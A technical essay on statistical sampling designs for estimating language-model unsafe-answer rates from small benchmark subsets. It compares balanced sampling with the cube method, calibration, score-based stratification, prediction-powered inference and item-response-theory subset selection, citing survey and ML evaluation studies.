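Chauvet and Tillé (2007), in *Application of Fast SAS Macros for Balancing Samples*, report how closely totals estimated from balanced samples match the true ones. They sampled from an artificial city of 26,471 addresses, modelled on the French census, and balanced on 18 features such as the number of working people and the number of women aged 20 to 39. With 5,294 addresses, every estimated total was within 0.06% of the true one. With 1,500 addresses the largest error was 0.41%, and in three separate samples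 of 500 it was between 1.4 and 1.8%. The larger errors may not be due to sample size alone, because the smaller samples also used unequal selection probabilities, and the samples of 500 had to satisfy about twice as many constraints to avoid overlapping.

Hasler and colleagues point out that the cube method does not necessarily give the most balanced design for a set of inclusion probabilities. Their genetic algorithm, which improves a design by repeatedly varying it and keeping the better versions, can achieve substantially better balance. But the extra balance improves the estimate only if the features predict unsafe answers.

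### Weights that stay fixed

Survey statisticians often match known totals after the draw instead, by *calibration*, which adjusts the weights of the sampled items. In the form that Deville and Tillé test, the corrected estimate is

Ŷ + (X − X̂)·b̂,

where the sample itself supplies the coefficients b̂. If the sample contains too few French prompts, for example, the correction shifts the estimate by the shortfall times the estimated effect of French. Calibration needs only the features' totals and their values in the sample, whereas balancing needs every item's values before the draw. It also lets the analyst choose features after seeing the data, and it can repair a sample from which some answers are missing.

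Its drawback is that the weights depend on the draw and can become extreme or even negative. An unsafe answer to an item with a negative weight lowers the estimated unsafe rate. In a balanced sample of 400 items with equal inclusion probabilities, each item represents ten benchmark items. The estimated unsafe rate is then the share of unsafe answers in the sample, which anyone can recompute, and the weights are the same for every model and every question about the results.

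Deville and Tillé consider balancing most useful when the weights should not change and everyone responds, as in quality control. Benchmark evaluation fits that description fairly well, since the evaluator has all the prompts and can rerun any that fail for technical reasons. Deville and Tillé still recommend calibrating after a balanced draw, to remove the small imbalance that remains.

Negative weights are also less likely for a benchmark than for many surveys. With 400 items and 20 features, calibration would typically change a weight by about a fifth, for example from 10 to 8 or 12. A weight would have to fall by more than 100% to turn negative, which is likely only for items with very unusual features.

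### Evidence from French and Swedish surveys

The method's reputation rests largely on its use at Insee. Deville and Tillé reported in 2004 that balanced sampling in several projects there had reduced variance by 20 to 90% compared with simple random sampling, which is equivalent to reducing the standard error by 11 to 68%. According to the residual-variance formula, reductions of this size require an R² between 0.2 and 0.9.

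Such values are plausible for the French projects, some of which sampled whole municipalities. A town with twice as many people tends to have about twice as many households, workers and pensioners, so a few known totals predict many unknown ones. Simple random sampling is also easy to improve on when the units vary greatly in size. A single yes-or-no answer from a model has no predictor comparable to a town's population.

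Deville and Tillé's own simulation used a harder comparison. They took a standard test population of 284 Swedish municipalities, removed the four largest and grouped the rest into 50 clusters. They drew 1,000 balanced and 1,000 unbalanced samples of 20 clusters each, selecting clusters with probability proportional to their 1975 population. The balanced samples matched the population totals for municipal tax revenue, Social Democratic council seats and municipal employees, which with the fixed sample size made four balancing variables. Deville and Tillé calculated both the plain Horvitz–Thompson estimate and a calibrated estimate from each sample, so there were four strategies to compare.

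The table shows the mean squared errors for six of the eight outcomes not used for balancing, relative to those of the plain estimate from unbalanced samples.

| Outcome | Unbalanced, plain | Balanced, plain | Unbalanced, calibrated | Balanced, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 1985 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Conservative council seats | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| All council seats | 1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
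| Real estate value | 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Council seats of other parties | 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Conservative minus Social Democratic seats | 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Balancing reduced the error of the plain estimate for all eight outcomes, with relative errors from 0.15 for real estate value to 0.91 for the 1985 population. The other features added little for the 1985 population because selection in proportion to the 1975 population already captures most of what can be predicted about it.

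Balancing compares less favorably with calibration. Calibrating an unbalanced sample gave a smaller error than balancing alone for five of the eight outcomes. Combining the two was best for nearly all outcomes, but for half of them it improved on calibration alone by 7% or less. These samples were also very small for four features. Even the variables that the method tried to balance had relative errors of 0.12 to 0.17, so balancing would probably come closer to calibration in a sample of 400.

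Calibration sometimes produced negative weights, as Deville and Tillé had warned. At least one weight was negative in 32% of the calibrated unbalanced samples, but in only one of the calibrated balanced samples.

### Choosing uncertain items more often

So far every item has had the same chance of selection, but the cube method accepts any inclusion probabilities. Once balancing has removed the predictable part of the outcome, the expected variance of the estimated total is

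Σ σₖ² (1/πₖ − 1), summed over all N items,

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the residual for item k. For a given sample size, this sum is smallest when πₖ is proportional to σₖ. An item whose answer is almost certain can have a small chance of selection, because its residual will be close to zero anyway. For a yes-or-no outcome, σₖ is largest when the chance of an unsafe answer is 50%.

When a tenth of the prompts have an unsafe rate of 53% and the rest 3%, the best selection probabilities are about 0.24 for the risky prompts and 0.084 for the others. The sample of 400 then includes about 98 risky prompts instead of 40. The standard error falls to 0.96 points, from 1.08 with balancing alone and 1.29 with simple random sampling. Each risky prompt in the sample represents about four prompts and each of the others about twelve, so the estimate has to weight them accordingly.

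When inclusion probabilities are unequal, fixing the sample size does not guarantee that the weights add up to N, the total number of items. Chauvet and Tillé therefore advise balancing on a constant as well as on the inclusion probabilities. Both variables are always available, and balancing on the constant makes the weights add up to N, at least approximately.

Machine-learning researchers have developed the same idea for buying data labels. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) train a model to predict the labels and spend the labelling budget mainly on cases where its predictions are uncertain. They measure the benefit as the share of the budget saved while keeping the confidence interval the same width. Their basic design selects cases independently, as if tossing a separate weighted coin for each.

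An example from epidemiology is *Scalable and Efficient Multiple Imputation for Case-Cohort Studies via Influence Function-Based Supersampling* (Kim and Shin, 2025), which combines unequal selection probabilities with balancing on several variables. In the large health study it considers, blood tests are too expensive to run on more than a few participants, so the missing results have to be filled in statistically. Filling them in for everyone takes too much computing time, so Kim and Shin use the cube method to choose a subset. People who would shift the final estimate more are more likely to be selected, and the sample is balanced on the amounts by which they would shift it. Kim and Shin report much more precise estimates than with a random subset. They also calibrate the weights, so the comparison with random selection does not isolate the effect of balancing.

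### Balanced Active Inference

The closest machine-learning test of the cube method comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Active Inference*, who add it to Zrnic and Candès's approach. They assume a large set of N cases with known features and a budget for labelling about n of them, and they want the average label. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train one model on existing labelled data to predict the label, and another to predict the size of the first model's error. Call the two predictions for case k fₖ and uₖ.
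2. Set the inclusion probability πₖ halfway between the equal rate n/N and a rate proportional to uₖ. The equal part prevents tiny probabilities, which would produce huge weights.
3. Draw the sample with the cube method, balancing on uₖ.
4. Average the predictions over all N cases and correct them with the labelled cases, each of which contributes its error (yₖ − fₖ)/πₖ to the estimated total.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the resulting estimate is approximately normal in large samples and at least as precise as with independent selection. To state the difference, let f(X) be the true average label of cases with features X, and f̂(X) the model's prediction. Independent selection adds the term

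E[(f(X) − f̂(X))² × (1/π(X) − 1)]

to the variance. This term comes from the predictor's systematic errors, and it disappears if the predictor is right on average for every kind of case. Balancing on u alone can remove the whole term only if the systematic errors are proportional to u. Otherwise it removes just the part that is.

Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that this theory covers averages but not more general targets, for which Chen and colleagues provide no confidence intervals. Unsafe rates and safety gaps are averages, so this limitation does not affect them.

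The experiments used three synthetic datasets and eight real ones. Six of the real datasets have numerical outcomes, such as bicycle rentals and concrete strength. The other two, credit card fraud and a post-election survey, are classification tasks. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment 10,000 times and built intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They report that the intervals matched this target. The table gives average interval widths for seven datasets with a labelling budget of 0.1.

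| Dataset | Simple random sampling, no predictions | Uniform sampling with predictions | Independent active sampling | Balanced active sampling | Balanced compared with independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 0.3171 | 0.1690 | 0.1443 | 0.0722 | −50% |
| Nonlinear (synthetic) | 0.7786 | 0.3626 | 0.2963 | 0.1370 | −54% |
| Life | 3.0828 | 1.4509 | 1.3050 | 0.7265 | −44% |
| Concrete | 7.1217 | 3.9367 | 3.7415 | 2.6406 | −29% |
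| Superconductor | 3.2664 | 1.6711 | 1.5950 | 1.1680 | −27% |
| Communities | 0.0722 | 0.0516 | 0.0509 | 0.0466 | −8% |
| Post-election | 0.0571 | 0.0426 | 0.0403 | 0.0381 | −5% |

Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the width by balancing saves about three quarters of the labels needed for the same precision. The 5% reduction on the post-election survey saves about 11%. Of the datasets in the table, that survey has the outcome most like a safe or unsafe answer.

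The fraud data also resemble a safety benchmark in that the outcome is rare, with 492 frauds in about 284,000 transactions. Chen and colleagues report that balanced sampling gave the lowest error and the narrowest intervals on these data too. However, they used samples of tens of thousands of transactions, far more than the 400 items in the benchmark example.

### How much comes from a fixed sample size?

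When items are selected independently, the sample size is random, so a draw planned for a labeling budget of 400 items might select 380 or 420. Some of the advantage in the table may come from fixing the sample size, which does not require a balancing algorithm.

If the inclusion probabilities were fully proportional to u, balancing on u would amount to balancing on the inclusion probabilities, which only fixes the sample size. Chen and colleagues mix in equal probabilities, so the constraint is not quite the same in their experiments. With their half-and-half mixture, the sample size is

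(n/2) × (1 + N̂/N),

where N̂ is the sum of the weights of the selected cases. If the weights add up to 10% too much, the sample is 5% too large. Balancing on u thus holds half of the sample size fixed and leaves the other half to vary with N̂.

Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, measure how much fixing the sample size improves precision without any other balancing. They use *conditional Poisson sampling*, which in its simplest form tosses a separate coin for each case and repeats the whole set of tosses until exactly n cases are selected. They adjust the coins' probabilities so that each case keeps its intended inclusion probability. They prove that, in large samples, this method is never less precise than independent selection. The gain depends mainly on whether the predictor's errors tend to be in one direction, because each extra labelled case then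 shifts the estimate the same way.

In Skalnes and Oberst's tests on synthetic data, fixing the sample size made no significant difference when the predictor was unbiased. When they shifted the predictor up by 1 unit everywhere, with random noise that had a standard deviation of 1, fixing the size reduced the root mean squared error by 30%. On data from the Pew post-election survey, fixing the size made no significant difference with the original predictors. After they deliberately biased those predictors, it reduced the error by 16% for estimates of Joe Biden's approval and 13% for Donald Trump's.

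A more natural source of bias is training the predictor on a different population. Skalnes and Oberst trained one on incomes in California and used it to estimate average incomes in four other states, where its predictions were 8 to 29% too high. Fixing the sample size reduced the error by 3% in Alabama and 4% in Oregon, the two states with the largest bias, and made no significant difference in Massachusetts or Texas.

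These results suggest that fixing the sample size could explain a gain as small as the 5% on Chen and colleagues' post-election data, if the predictor was somewhat biased. It is less likely to explain the largest gains. With equal inclusion probabilities, fixing the sample size would halve the error only if the predictor's average error were about 1.7 times the standard deviation of its errors. Balancing on u has a similar limitation. Because u predicts how large an error will be but not its direction, balancing on it helps only if the errors lean one way overall.

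Neither set of experiments separates the two effects. Chen and colleagues did not test active sampling with a fixed size and no balancing, while Skalnes and Oberst compared their method with independent and simple random sampling but not with the cube method.

An evaluator choosing 400 prompts would normally fix the number even with simple random sampling. Any part of Chen and colleagues' gain that comes from a fixed sample size is therefore no reason to prefer the cube method. The Swedish simulation is better evidence on whether balancing itself helps, because its unbalanced samples also had a fixed size.

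Skalnes and Oberst also show the danger of favoring the wrong cases when sampling. Their biased predictor put approval of Trump at 65%, when the true figure was 30%. Using it to set the inclusion probabilities produced an error 86% larger than that of simple random sampling, even with a fixed sample size. Matching the accuracy of simple random sampling would then take about three and a half times as many labels. A safety evaluator runs a similar risk when guessing which prompts will be difficult for a new model, since safety training may have changed its answers to those prompts. Equal probabilities avoid this risk and still allow balancing on topic, language and length.

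### The missing test on benchmark items

No published study appears to have tested the cube method on language-model benchmark items yet, and none of the datasets that Chen and colleagues list is such a benchmark. Researchers have already applied active sampling to AI evaluation. Skalnes and Oberst cite work by Angelopoulos and colleagues on balancing its cost against its accuracy, but the method in that work selects cases independently.

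A direct test would take little work wherever complete item-by-item results for several models already exist. A researcher could treat the full results as the truth, draw thousands of sets of 400 items by each method, and compare the errors in the estimated safety gaps. The comparison should include calibrated estimates and stratified samples of the same size, because the Swedish results suggest that calibration after the draw can provide much of the benefit of balancing. Until someone runs this test, the best guide to the likely gain is the R² of the features, which Davezies and colleagues also found to determine the gain in randomized trials.

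## The case for simple strata and correction after the draw

Other methods can achieve the saving that R² predicts. An evaluator can combine the features into one predicted score per item and stratify on that score, or draw an ordinary random sample and correct the estimate afterwards. Survey statisticians did both long before 2004, and either is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The argument for these methods is that they remove nearly all the variance the features can predict, so the cube method can add little.

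### Ten strata from any number of features

Suppose a prediction model trained on earlier results gives each item k a score pₖ, its estimated chance of an unsafe answer. The evaluator sorts the 4,000 items by score, cuts the list into ten equal strata and draws a tenth of each. The estimated unsafe rate is

Σ (Nₕ/N) ȳₕ, summed over the strata,

where ȳₕ is the unsafe rate among the items drawn from stratum h.

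Crossing the AILuminate labels produced 2,304 cells, but stratifying on the score produces ten strata with 40 sampled items each, however many labels went into the score. The score can also reflect combinations of labels. A prediction model can learn that French prompts from skilled users are dangerous even if neither label indicates danger on its own. Balancing on separate labels missed this pattern in the eight-prompt example.

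Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) give the theory behind this approach in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They prove that if the score equals the true chance of the outcome given the features, the strata that group the scores most tightly also give the smallest expected error. The evaluator then gains nothing by stratifying on the features themselves. They set the boundaries between strata with k-means clustering, which minimizes the squared differences within groups.

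A few strata are usually enough. If the scores are spread evenly over a range, H equal strata leave 1/H² of the scores' variance inside the strata, so five strata remove 96% of the variance and ten remove 99%.

### Correcting an ordinary draw

The simplest correction is the *difference estimator*, which dates from the 1970s. It starts with the average score over the whole benchmark and adds the average error of the scores in the sample:

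(1/N) Σ pₖ over all N items + (1/n) Σ (yₖ − pₖ) over the sampled items.

If the scores are too low by two points on average, the second term adds about two points back. The estimate is unbiased under simple random sampling even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the evaluator fixed them before seeing the sampled outcomes.

The *regression estimator* lets the data decide how much to trust the score. It is the correction that Deville and Tillé used in their simulation, here with the score as the only feature:

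ȳ + b̂ × (average score in the benchmark − average score in the sample).

Here ȳ is the unsafe rate in the sample, and b̂ is the slope from regressing the sampled outcomes on their scores. If the slope is zero, the scores don't affect the estimate, and a slope of one gives the difference estimator.

Calibration, which adjusts the weights, looks for new weights wₖ, as close as possible to the original 1/πₖ, that satisfy

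Σ wₖxₖ over the sampled items = Σ xₖ over all N items.

When closeness is measured by squared distance, this gives the regression estimator, which Tillé describes as a special case of calibration. If the features are only group labels, both methods amount to *poststratification*, in which the evaluator computes the unsafe rate in each group and combines the rates using the groups' known sizes.

For example, suppose a tenth of the benchmark's prompts are risky, but a simple random sample of 400 includes 46 of them instead of the expected 40. The model answers 24 of those 46 unsafely, and 11 of the other 354. The raw estimate is 35/400, or 8.75%. The unsafe rates in the two groups are 52.2% and 3.1%, and weighting them by the groups' shares of the benchmark, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 8.0%. This correction removes the error caused by the six extra risky prompts.

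Machine-learning researchers know these estimators as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a framework that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the basic PPI formula for an average is identical to the difference estimator. A later version, PPI++, has a tuning parameter that corresponds to the regression slope.

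The two traditions differ mainly in what they estimate. Prediction-powered inference usually treats the items as draws from an infinite population, so its variance includes a term for uncertainty in the average prediction. An evaluator who has a prediction for every item and wants only the benchmark's own unsafe rate can drop this term, because the average prediction is then known exactly.

### One source of savings

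Stratifying on a score, correcting with it and balancing on it all remove the same part of the variance. Suppose the score pₖ equals the true chance of an unsafe answer on item k. The outcome's variance over the benchmark, S², is then the sum of the variance of the scores, R² × S², and a residual variance that all three methods leave in place, which is the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) and equals (1 − R²) × S². Fine strata remove the first part by keeping the scores nearly constant within each stratum. The difference estimator removes it by subtracting the score from each outcome. Balancing removes it by making the sample's average score match the benchmark's.

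With an R² of 0.3, all three methods therefore reduce the standard error by about 16%, the figure calculated earlier for balancing. Using two of them together does not double the gain, because scores hardly vary within a fine stratum and there is little left to correct. Fogliato and colleagues found virtually no difference in precision between the plain and corrected estimates after stratification.

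A badly scaled score affects the methods differently. The difference estimator beats the plain sample average only if the best regression slope is above one half. If a grader's scores are too extreme, the correction can overshoot and increase the error. Fogliato and colleagues saw this on some image datasets, and calibrating the scores against known outcomes fixed it. Strata with equal numbers of items depend only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not affect them.

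The benefit of any of these methods depends on the score. In experiments with the image classifier CLIP, Fogliato and colleagues used ten strata based on predicted accuracy. Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by about 90% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and by about 80% on Stanford Cars. It saved no labels on DMLab Frames, where CLIP was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

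### Nineteen question-answering systems

In an October 2026 study of human evaluation, Liu and colleagues measured how much correction adds when the strata already use the score. They used four datasets in which people had already judged every response, so they could hide the judgments, reveal a sample and compare the estimate from it with the full result. AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017) record which of two responses people prefer. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions, with a human verdict on whether the cited evidence supports each answer.

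Two language models, Mistral and Qwen, produced the automatic scores for the preference data by judging each pair in both orders. An existing automatic grader scored the question-answering data. The team divided each natural group, such as a task category, into ten bins by score and sampled a quarter of the items in proportion to bin size.

Without stratification, the mean squared error was 7 to 62% higher in the eight preference comparisons and roughly 1.5 to 3 times as high for most of the question-answering systems. The gain from stratification vanished when the team shuffled the scores at random before forming the bins, so it came from the information in the scores.

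Correction then added very little. Liu and colleagues used the complete human judgments to calculate the best possible slope for each stratum, which no real evaluator could know. Even these slopes reduced the remaining error by only 1.00 to 3.48% for the preference data and 1.46 to 5.27% for the question-answering systems. When the team estimated the slopes from the sample instead, most of that gain disappeared. A version that shared slopes across strata and penalized large ones produced errors ranging from 2.5% lower to 0.5% higher than with no correction.

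The preference results also show that correction helps less as the strata become finer. Each table entry is the mean squared error after correction, relative to that of the uncorrected estimate with the same number of bins.

| Correction fitted to the sample | One bin per group | Five bins | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line per natural group | 0.62–0.95 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.01 |
| A separate slope in every bin | 0.62–0.95 | 1.00–1.02 | 1.03–1.09 |

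Correction reduced the error by 5 to 38% when there were no score strata, but fitting a separate slope in each of ten bins made the estimate worse. Curved corrections followed the same pattern, so the straight-line form did not limit the gain.

The study did not test the cube method, but using it to balance on the score within each stratum would remove the same linear part that the best slopes remove. By the residual-variance formula, the gain could be only about 1 to 5% in these data. A larger gain would require balancing on information missing from the score, such as a topic label that the automatic grader does not use.

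A score for a finished response is more informative than anything known about the prompt in advance, but stratifying by it requires running the model on every item. The large gains from stratification therefore apply to an evaluator who can collect 4,000 answers but only 400 human judgments. An evaluator who can run only 400 items has to predict from the prompts, with a lower R². Even then, correcting with a score that already defines fine strata should add little.

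Liu and colleagues also compared score strata with two versions of active statistical inference, which *Balanced Active Inference* extends. One version, RobustASI, had a lower error than uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but a lower error than plain score strata for only four. The other version had a lower error than score strata for seven. The earlier table of results for *Balanced Active Inference* did not include score strata as a baseline, so the gains it shows may overstate what the method adds to a simple design.

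### When unequal quotas help

So far, each stratum has contributed items in proportion to its size. *Neyman allocation* also takes more items from strata where outcomes vary more. For a total sample of n, the number from stratum h is

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NⱼSⱼ, with the sum over all strata j.

This is the stratified version of choosing uncertain items more often. In the earlier example, with unsafe rates of 53% in the risky tenth of prompts and 3% elsewhere, it gives the same 98 risky prompts and the same standard error of 0.96 points. But if a new model is unsafe on 8% of both groups, these quotas give a standard error of 1.37 points, compared with 1.29 for simple random sampling.

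When Liu and colleagues set quotas from the automatic scores instead of proportionally, the error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and rose for the other six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

For the system with the largest reduction, people gave identical verdicts within each of the five lowest-scoring strata. A couple of labels from each of those strata were enough, and the rest of the budget could go where verdicts differed. For the system with the largest increase, scores in the top stratum were close to 1, which implied that nearly all the answers there were good, so the formula cut the quota from 25 labels to five. But people rejected 23% of those answers. A safety evaluator would have the same problem if they sampled very few of the responses that an overconfident grader rates as safe.

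The error rose in 26 of 27 cases when the team pushed predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1, and fell in 20 when they pulled the probabilities towards the middle.

Using part of the label budget for a pilot was less reliable. When a fifth of the labels were used to learn the quotas, the estimates for all 19 systems were worse than with quotas set from the scores alone. Averaging the two sets of quotas improved on the score-only quotas for 17 systems, but in only one of the eight preference comparisons.

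The best evidence for unequal quotas on language-model benchmarks is an active-testing study that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026. The study uses a smaller model to predict which questions will be difficult for a larger model. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and the procedure groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary in meaning, which is called *semantic entropy*. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest are divided into four more.

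With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. In four comparisons at equal precision, it needed 15 to 28% fewer labels, with an average of 22.9%. In a separate test on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Redux, stratifying with proportional quotas reduced the error to 91.4% of that from uniform sampling, and the method's own quotas reduced it to 83.7%. Quotas based on perfect knowledge of each stratum's variance would have reduced it to 82.8%. About half of the method's gain therefore came from unequal quotas.

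The quotas were probably safe because they were only mildly unequal. The procedure estimates each stratum's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a right-or-wrong answer, and adds 0.75 to the estimate before setting the quotas. Apart from rounding, no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times that of another. In the worst question-answering case, by contrast, the quotas cut one stratum's sampling rate to a fifth.

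### Essays scored by ChatGPT

In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) combined stratification and correction to estimate the average quality of 25,996 student essays. ChatGPT scored every essay, and its scores correlated at 0.67 with the human scores. The researchers formed eight strata from ChatGPT's score and the essay's length, and used human scores for only 30% of the essays.

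They report a *variance inflation factor*, which is the variance of each estimate divided by the variance when humans score every essay. Some variance remains even with full scoring, because they treat the essays as a sample from a wider population. For the average of this particular collection, which corresponds to a benchmark's own unsafe rate, only the factor's excess over 1 matters. The last column of the table gives that excess as a share of the excess with human scores alone.

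| Method | Variance inflation factor | Excess over 1 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, human scores only | 3.31 | 2.31 | 100% |
| Simple random sample, difference estimator | 2.55 | 1.55 | 67% |
| Eight strata, proportional quotas, difference estimator | 1.93 | 0.93 | 40% |
| Eight strata, Neyman quotas, difference estimator | 1.88 | 0.88 | 38% |

The large drop from 2.55 to 1.93 is compatible with the finding that stratification and correction overlap, because part of it came from the strata making up for ChatGPT's badly scaled scores. The correction that gave 2.55 used a slope fixed at 1, but the scores were too high overall, and by the most for the essays ChatGPT rated highest. With a correlation of 0.67, a fitted slope would leave 1 − 0.67², or about 55%, of the excess instead of 67%. The rest of the gain from the strata probably came from essay length and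 from errors that do not follow a straight line.

The figures come from a single draw per method, though Mozer and colleagues saw the same pattern in 20 more. The Neyman quotas barely improved on proportional quotas, even though they used the true variances within the strata, which an evaluator would not know, so the team recommends proportional quotas for most purposes. In the same team's study of 5,294 essays from a randomized trial, the factor fell from 3.28 to 2.91 with correction, 2.44 with strata and 2.35 with Neyman quotas.

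### The cost of fitted coefficients

Jauslin and colleagues say that samplers should always balance when they have the features to do so. Tillé notes another drawback of weights that change from draw to draw. The usual variance formula for the regression estimator leaves out this variation, so it tends to make the estimate look too precise.

Under simple random sampling, fitting p slopes to n items multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly 1 + p/n if p is much smaller than n. Each slope therefore reduces precision about as much as losing one sampled item. With 20 features and 400 items, the variance rises by about 5%, which would cancel the benefit of features with an R² of 0.05. With 100 items, the increase is 20% or more, and a few calibrated weights could turn negative.

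This objection is serious for a small sample with many features. It matters little for a single score, which needs only one slope, and not at all for the difference estimator, which needs none. Researchers can also use data from other tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes a method that uses those tasks to learn how to rescale the predictions, then fits only the final slope on the task of interest.

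### One score for two models

Another objection is that a score may work for one model and fail for another. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of four kinds of prompt, and two models have these unsafe rates:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English, naive user | 5% | 25% |
| French, naive user | 25% | 45% |
| English, skilled user | 25% | 5% |
| French, skilled user | 45% | 25% |

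Stratifying on a score that perfectly predicts model A's unsafe rate puts the two middle rows in the same stratum, because A is unsafe on 25% of each. Model B's average unsafe rate is 25% in all three strata, so this stratification doesn't reduce the variance of B's estimate, even though language and user type explain 11% of the variance in B's outcomes. Balancing on those two labels removes that 11% for B and the same share for A, because both models' unsafe rates are linear functions of the labels.

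Such reversals occur in practice. Gemma's and Mistral's compliance rates moved in opposite directions on Malayalam prompts. A separate score for each model would avoid the problem, and Liu and colleagues gave each of the 19 systems its own strata, but a fixed set of 400 items can have only one stratification. Crossing the scores of several models would soon leave too few items per cell, and scores for future models are not yet available.

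How to set unequal quotas also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) consider the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between older and younger patients. They show that the best labeling rule for estimating each group's average is not generally best for estimating the odds ratio. Liu and colleagues likewise found that quotas that improved most systems' individual estimates could make it harder to pick the best system.

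The objection is much weaker against correction after the draw. Analysts can use the same 400 items for both models and correct each model's results with its own slopes. In the example, regressing each model's outcomes on language and user type removes the explained 11% for both.

The corrections do have to be separate for each model when they rely on an automatic grader. Mozer shows that applying one pooled correction to two groups leaves a bias equal to the difference between the grader's average errors in the two groups. Suppose the grader misses unsafe answers on 2% of model A's items and makes no errors on model B's. The pooled correction shifts both models' rates by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison. If model A's true rate of unsafe answers is 3 points higher than model B's, the measured gap is 1 point, however many human labels the evaluator buys.

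### Balancing first and correcting afterwards

Tillé still recommends balancing the draw and then calibrating, as he and Deville did in 2004. He advises including the balancing features in the calibration, because calibrating only on new features can undo the balancing. He concedes that calibration alone works better than balancing alone when the features predict the outcome almost perfectly, because a balanced sample still has a small rounding error.

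That concession matters little for a benchmark, because R² is far from 1 for yes-or-no safety outcomes. Since every feature is known for every item, balancing and then correcting is feasible and should be at least slightly better than correction alone. In a balanced sample, the feature averages already match those of the full item pool, so errors in the fitted slopes have almost no effect on the estimate. This removes most of the 1 + p/n penalty, which for 20 features and 400 items is equivalent to about 20 graded items per model.

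## The case for picking items from earlier models' results

Balancing, stratification and correction all depend on how well the features predict unsafe answers, and labels such as topic or language may predict them poorly. For example, two French prompts from skilled users would have the same labels even if 40 of 50 earlier models answered the first unsafely and none answered the second unsafely. Many researchers who want shorter benchmarks therefore use earlier models' answers to the same items.

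Suppose past results divide the 4,000 prompts into three groups: 80% that earlier models handled well, 15% with a mixed record and 5% that most of them failed. If a new model's unsafe rates in these groups are 1%, 20% and 84%, its overall rate is 8% and the groups explain about 47% of the variance, which few prompt labels could match.

Most of this research uses past results to choose one fixed subset, which every later model then answers, instead of drawing items at random.

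### From past answers to a short test

Earlier models' results can be arranged in a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each item. One way to use the table is to cluster its columns. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a method called Anchor Points, which groups items that the same models got right and wrong. The evaluator runs only the most central item in each cluster and weights its score by the cluster's size.

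*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, describes each item with a few parameters. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a safe answer to item k is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aₖ(θ − bₖ))).

Here θ is the model's ability, or general tendency to answer safely. The difficulty bₖ is the ability at which a safe answer has a 50% chance, and the discrimination aₖ controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. An item's *Fisher information*, aₖ²P(1 − P), measures how much its answer helps in estimating ability. An item with aₖ = 2 and bₖ = 0 has information 1 for a model with ability 0, but only 0.07 for a model with ability 2, because that model will almost certainly answer safely. A fixed test uses items that are informative across the usual range of abilities. An adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and then picks the most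 informative remaining item, so different models get different items.

The best-known early example is tinyBenchmarks, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024. They clustered items by their fitted parameters and used 100 questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000 questions. The average error was under 2%.

Other researchers skip the clusters and search directly for a subset that reproduces known scores. Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, minimize

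Q = √ Σ (full score of model j − subset score of model j)², summed over the earlier models.

They try two searches. The first draws 100 random subsets and keeps the one with the smallest Q. The second, *simulated annealing*, repeatedly replaces one item and always accepts an improvement. To help avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes accepts a worse subset, but less often as the search goes on.

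### How random items compare

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EssenceBench, the method with the most striking headline result. EssenceBench removes near-duplicate items, then uses a genetic algorithm to search for the subset that best predicts full scores. With 50 of the roughly 10,000 items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 95% of models stay within 5% of their true rank, where 5% means five places in a ranking of 100 models. The 2025 version of the paper gave the margin for this degree of compression as 5% in the abstract but 10% in the detailed results.

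The 2025 version also compares EssenceBench with randomly chosen items. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points for four of its five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Random, 50 items | EssenceBench, 50 items | Random, 400 items | EssenceBench, 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.57 | 2.26 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.69 | 2.77 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 3.50 | 2.51 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
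| MMLU | 3.50 | 2.41 | 1.34 | 0.69 |

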